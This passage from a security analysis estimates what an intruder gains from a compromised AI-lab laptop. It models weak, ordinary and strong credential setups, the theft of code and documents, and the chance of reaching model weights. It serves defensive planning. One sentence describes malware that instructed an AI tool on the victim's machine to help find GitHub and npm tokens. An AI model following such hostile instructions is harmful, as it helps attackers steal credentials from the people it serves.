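If detection takes 122 days, an ordinary 14-day session gives a thief 14 days of access, while a key with no expiry date gives all 122. Expiry dates therefore help most at companies that are slow to notice intruders.

### Why a few hours can be enough for code

The GitHub breach began with a token stolen from a developer of the Nx Console tool. The malware used that token within 74 seconds of running (Hsu, 2026, *Postmortem*). The attacker was active in the company's repositories for a week before publishing the poisoned add-on. None of the company's systems raised an alarm, but a maintainer happened to read a routine email about an unexpected release.

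GitHub detected its own compromise on the day it happened and still lost about 3,800 repositories. Six hours on the hotel connection in the earlier example would carry 135 gigabytes, equivalent to 45 million pages of text. Software can also do the searching, as in a case Mandiant investigated where malware instructed an AI tool already on the victim's machine to help it find GitHub and npm tokens.

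Some intruders take longer, such as the one at CircleCI, who did not take customers' data until the sixth day. Finding the one useful document among thousands probably takes longer than downloading every accessible repository.

An intruder's chance of finding and copying what they want can be estimated as *T* / (*T* + *H*), where *T* is the usable time in hours and *H* is the number of hours that would give them an even chance. The examples here set *H* at two hours for code and ten for documents and chat. Both figures are guesses, though the GitHub case suggests that two hours is about the right order for code.

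| Usable time | Chance of getting the code | Chance of getting the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (a copied hardware-bound session) | 8% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 38% |
| 60 hours | 97% | 86% |
| 336 hours | 99% | 97% |

Cutting an intruder's time from 336 hours to 60 lowers the chance of losing the code by less than three percentage points. Slowing bulk downloads reduces that chance more. If download limits raised *H* for code from two hours to 20, an intruder with six hours would have a 23% chance of getting the code instead of 75%.

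### The inputs

In the table below, "measured" marks a figure from an incident, a published setting or a dataset, and "assumed" marks one that a defender should replace. The only expert judgment comes from RAND's benchmarks, which help to estimate how easily a login leads to the weights.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until revocation | 19 days | Under a day to 122 days | Measured |
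| Life of an ordinary browser session | 14 days | Hours to weeks | Measured (a default setting) |
| Life of a cloud login | 16 hours | 15 minutes to 36 hours | Measured (a default setting) |
| Use of the travel laptop | 6 hours a day for 10 days | 3 to 10 hours; 3 to 14 days | Assumed |
| *H* for code | 2 hours | 30 minutes to 20 hours | Assumed |
| *H* for documents and chat | 10 hours | 2 to 40 hours | Assumed |
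| Share of a six-month research lead that one device exposes | 10% | 1% to 50% | Assumed |
| Worth of each 1% of that lead | $14 million | $1.4 million to $54 million | Measured rate of progress, assumed spending |
| Worth of contacts | $5 million | $1 million to $50 million | Assumed |
| Worth of the weights | $3.7 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | Assumed |
| Chance that a login leads to the weights | 5%, 0.5% or 0.02%, by setup | A third to three times as much | Assumed, guided by expert judgment |

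The research accessible through the device is worth about $140 million, using the earlier method of converting a research lead into the cost of extra compute. This consists of $30 million for notes on the disk, $15 million for code on the disk, $55 million for documents and chat accessible with session tokens, and $40 million for code and results accessible with SSH and cloud keys. The logins account for more of the value because servers hold more than the laptop does.

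The other two prices are rougher. The $5 million for contacts is based on a guess that a good contact map saves half the budget of a large state operation, which RAND caps at $10 million. The weights are valued at the whole six-month lead, because a thief who can run the developer's best model has caught up until the next release.

### Three laptops compared

The weak setup is a laptop with long-lived keys and a lot of local code. The ordinary setup is a managed laptop with short-lived cloud logins and ordinary browser sessions. The strong setup is a travel laptop with hardware-bound credentials, restricted access and weights that stay on servers behind tight limits. Each cell lists the chance that the asset is on the device or within reach, the chance that the intruder gets it in time, and the expected yield, in that order.

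| Asset | Worth | Weak | Ordinary | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session tokens | $55M | 100% × 97% = $53M | 100% × 97% = $53M | 30% × 86% = $14M |
| SSH and cloud keys | $40M | 100% × 100% = $40M | 60% × 89% = $21M | 5% × 97% = $2M |
| Code on the disk | $15M | 100% × 100% = $15M | 80% × 100% = $12M | 2% × 100% = $0.3M |
| Notes on the disk | $30M | 100% × 100% = $30M | 90% × 100% = $27M | 10% × 100% = $3M |
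| Contacts | $5M | 100% × 100% = $5M | 100% × 100% = $5M | 100% × 100% = $5M |
| Weights | $3.7B | 5% × 90% = $167M | 0.5% × 50% = $9M | 0.02% × 10% = $0.1M |
| **Total** | | **About $310M** | **About $130M** | **About $24M** |

More than half of the weakly protected laptop's yield comes from a 5% chance that an old key with broad permissions leads to the weights. Ordinary protection nearly eliminates that chance. It reduces the rest of the yield only from $143 million to $119 million, because the engineer's documents and chat are just as easy to open.

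The travel laptop yields less mostly because it can open so little. If the company let the traveller use the usual chat, documents and repositories, the chances of reaching them would return to the ordinary laptop's 100% and 60%. The total would then rise from $24 million to about $79 million, even though the laptop's own disk is nearly empty and every credential is in a chip.

Hardware binding matters much more against a thief who has only a readable copy of the disk. Such a thief would get about $9 million from the travel laptop, more than half of it from contacts. A copy of the ordinary laptop's disk would be worth almost as much as control of the laptop.

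### What happens when the inputs change

The totals themselves are very uncertain. If the device exposes between 1% and 50% of the lead, and the worth of contacts and weights also varies across its range, the yields run as follows:

- weak: $60 million to $1.2 billion
- ordinary: $15 million to $640 million
- strong: $3 million to $150 million

Although the ranges overlap, the weak setup always yields the most and the strong setup the least. The same research, contacts and weights are at stake in all three, so if the value is high for one laptop, it is high for the others too.

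If the company cuts off access on the first day, the yield excluding model weights falls from $143 million to about $101 million for the weak laptop, from $119 million to $83 million for the ordinary one, and from $24 million to $16 million for the strong one. A weak laptop whose compromise the company spots within hours still yields about four times as much as a travel laptop that nobody suspects until the trip ends.

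**Slower detection.** The table counts a fixed amount of research, but an intruder who keeps access also reads new work. If each month of access exposes a tenth of that month's progress, and the recipient can use half of what is exposed, each extra month is worth about $23 million at the same prices. Four months, roughly the median for espionage, would add about $90 million. An intruder with long-lived keys can keep reading without the laptop, and one with ordinary sessions can do so as long as they can copy new ones. The company cancels a travel laptop's access when the traveller gets home, so it doesn't allow this continued reading.

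If the weights are worth $10 billion, they add $450 million to the yield from a weakly protected laptop and $25 million to the yield from one with ordinary protection. They still add almost nothing to the yield from a strongly protected laptop.

The ranking of the weak and ordinary laptops is less certain than these figures suggest. Apart from the weights, their yields differ by only 17%. An engineer with long-lived keys who keeps half as much on the disk would expose about as much as a colleague on a managed laptop. The ordinary setup is clearly better because of the guard on the weights, which is part of the servers rather than the laptop.

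The ranking of the assets changes with the level of protection. The weights rank first on the weak laptop, fifth on the ordinary one and last on the strong one. Session tokens rank first on both the ordinary and the strong laptop, but on the ordinary one they would only tie with the notes on the disk if the documents and chat they give access to were worth half as much. Contacts rise from last on the weak laptop to second on the strong one, because none of these measures protects them much while the engineer can still read mail.

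### A researcher, an infrastructure engineer and an executive

The figures so far are for a researcher. Two other roles need different inputs, all of them assumed and stated here relative to the researcher's. An infrastructure engineer's notes and chat reveal half as much about research, but their keys open every repository and they are ten times as likely to be able to reach the weights. An executive has no code or keys, but their documents cover more projects, so the material accessible through their session tokens is worth 50% more. Their contacts are worth five times as much.

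| On an ordinary managed laptop | Researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $114M | $88M | $107M |
| Contacts | $5M | $5M | $25M |
| Weights | $9M | $92M | None directly |
| **Total** | **About $130M** | **About $185M** | **About $130M** |

The infrastructure engineer ranks first only because of the weights. If a second person must approve access and only ten people can, the earlier example suggests that the state's chance of getting through falls by more than three-quarters. The infrastructure engineer's total would then drop to about $113 million, below the other two. The ranking therefore depends on the employer's approval rules, but a researcher's laptop stays valuable under any of them.

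The compromised engineer at CircleCI had this kind of role. After the breach, the company required staff who kept production access to prove their identity again before using it, partly so that a copied login session would no longer be enough.

The method undercounts what a thief could gain from an executive's laptop, which looks cheap to protect because it holds no code. The method assigns no value to negotiations, government contacts or plans for the next product. Executives also see research in condensed form, such as slides, and a five-page summary of what worked this quarter could save a thief most of the ten hours the model allows for searching. Under RAND's rules, an executive may also be among those who approve a copy of the weights, so a state that controls an engineer's laptop could want the executive's as well.

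### Other people's numbers

Few published figures are available to compare with these. TeamPCP asked $50,000 for GitHub's stolen code, a quick-sale price that comes to about $13 a repository. The group said it would sell to only one buyer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The most detailed attempt is Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of the quantitative approach they chose not to take. Dean estimates how likely a theft is and how well companies defend against one, but not how much the secrets are worth.

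Dean takes the most useful 10 kilobytes of information that a company produced in the past month and counts a theft as successful if the thief gets more than one kilobyte of it, or about 170 words. A company reaches a given level for secrets if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that level. Dean's figures of one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes for weights give a ratio of two billion, though he writes that stealing secrets needs around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights.

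By that standard, none of the three laptops is safe. Even the travel laptop can open some mail and chat, and one pasted message could exceed the limit. The estimate here assumes that value is spread evenly across the research, so a thief who gets a third of the material gets a third of the value. Dean's test suits a world in which a few sentences are worth more than everything else. If one note held all the value, a thief would get it from the travel laptop about 26% of the time (30% × 86%) and from the ordinary one about 97% of the time. The travel laptop would still cut the expected loss by roughly three-quarters, but the company would lose either everything or nothing.

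Dean estimates that in December 2026 the leading American company has about 2,000 employees with authorised access to more than a tenth of its most important recent secrets. This is consistent with the assumption that one device exposes a tenth, although Dean's figure covers one month's secrets and the estimate here covers a six-month lead. He expects the number of employees with this access to fall to 300 by April 2027 as the company restricts it. Each remaining device would yield as much as before, but a state would have 85% fewer to choose from.

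Dean also guesses that about 1% of those 2,000 people are leaking secrets to China, either as spies or under pressure. He starts from a rate of 0.5%, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. When he asked about ten people at a security workshop about a government project, their answers implied a lower rate. On average, they put the chance that 200 carefully chosen American researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person at 51%, which works out at about 0.36% per person if the risk is the same for each researcher and independent.

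A company could use Dean's 1% rate for people who leak as a stand-in for the chance that a state has compromised a given employee's laptop. The state's expected gain would then be about $1.3 million per employee with ordinary laptops and about $240,000 with the strong setup. That difference of roughly $1 million per employee would pay for many travel laptops. The rate for infected devices may differ, but even if it were 20 times lower, the strong setup would still reduce the state's expected gain by about $50,000 per employee.

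Dean forecast that in December 2026 OpenBrain's protection of its weights would be slightly above level three and its protection of secrets would be between levels two and three. In the security reviews reported that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were rated at or just below level three for weights. Dean adapted RAND's levels, so the scales aren't identical, but his forecast for weights was close and a little optimistic. There is no comparable public rating of how well either company protects its secrets, which make up most of what an engineer's laptop can yield.
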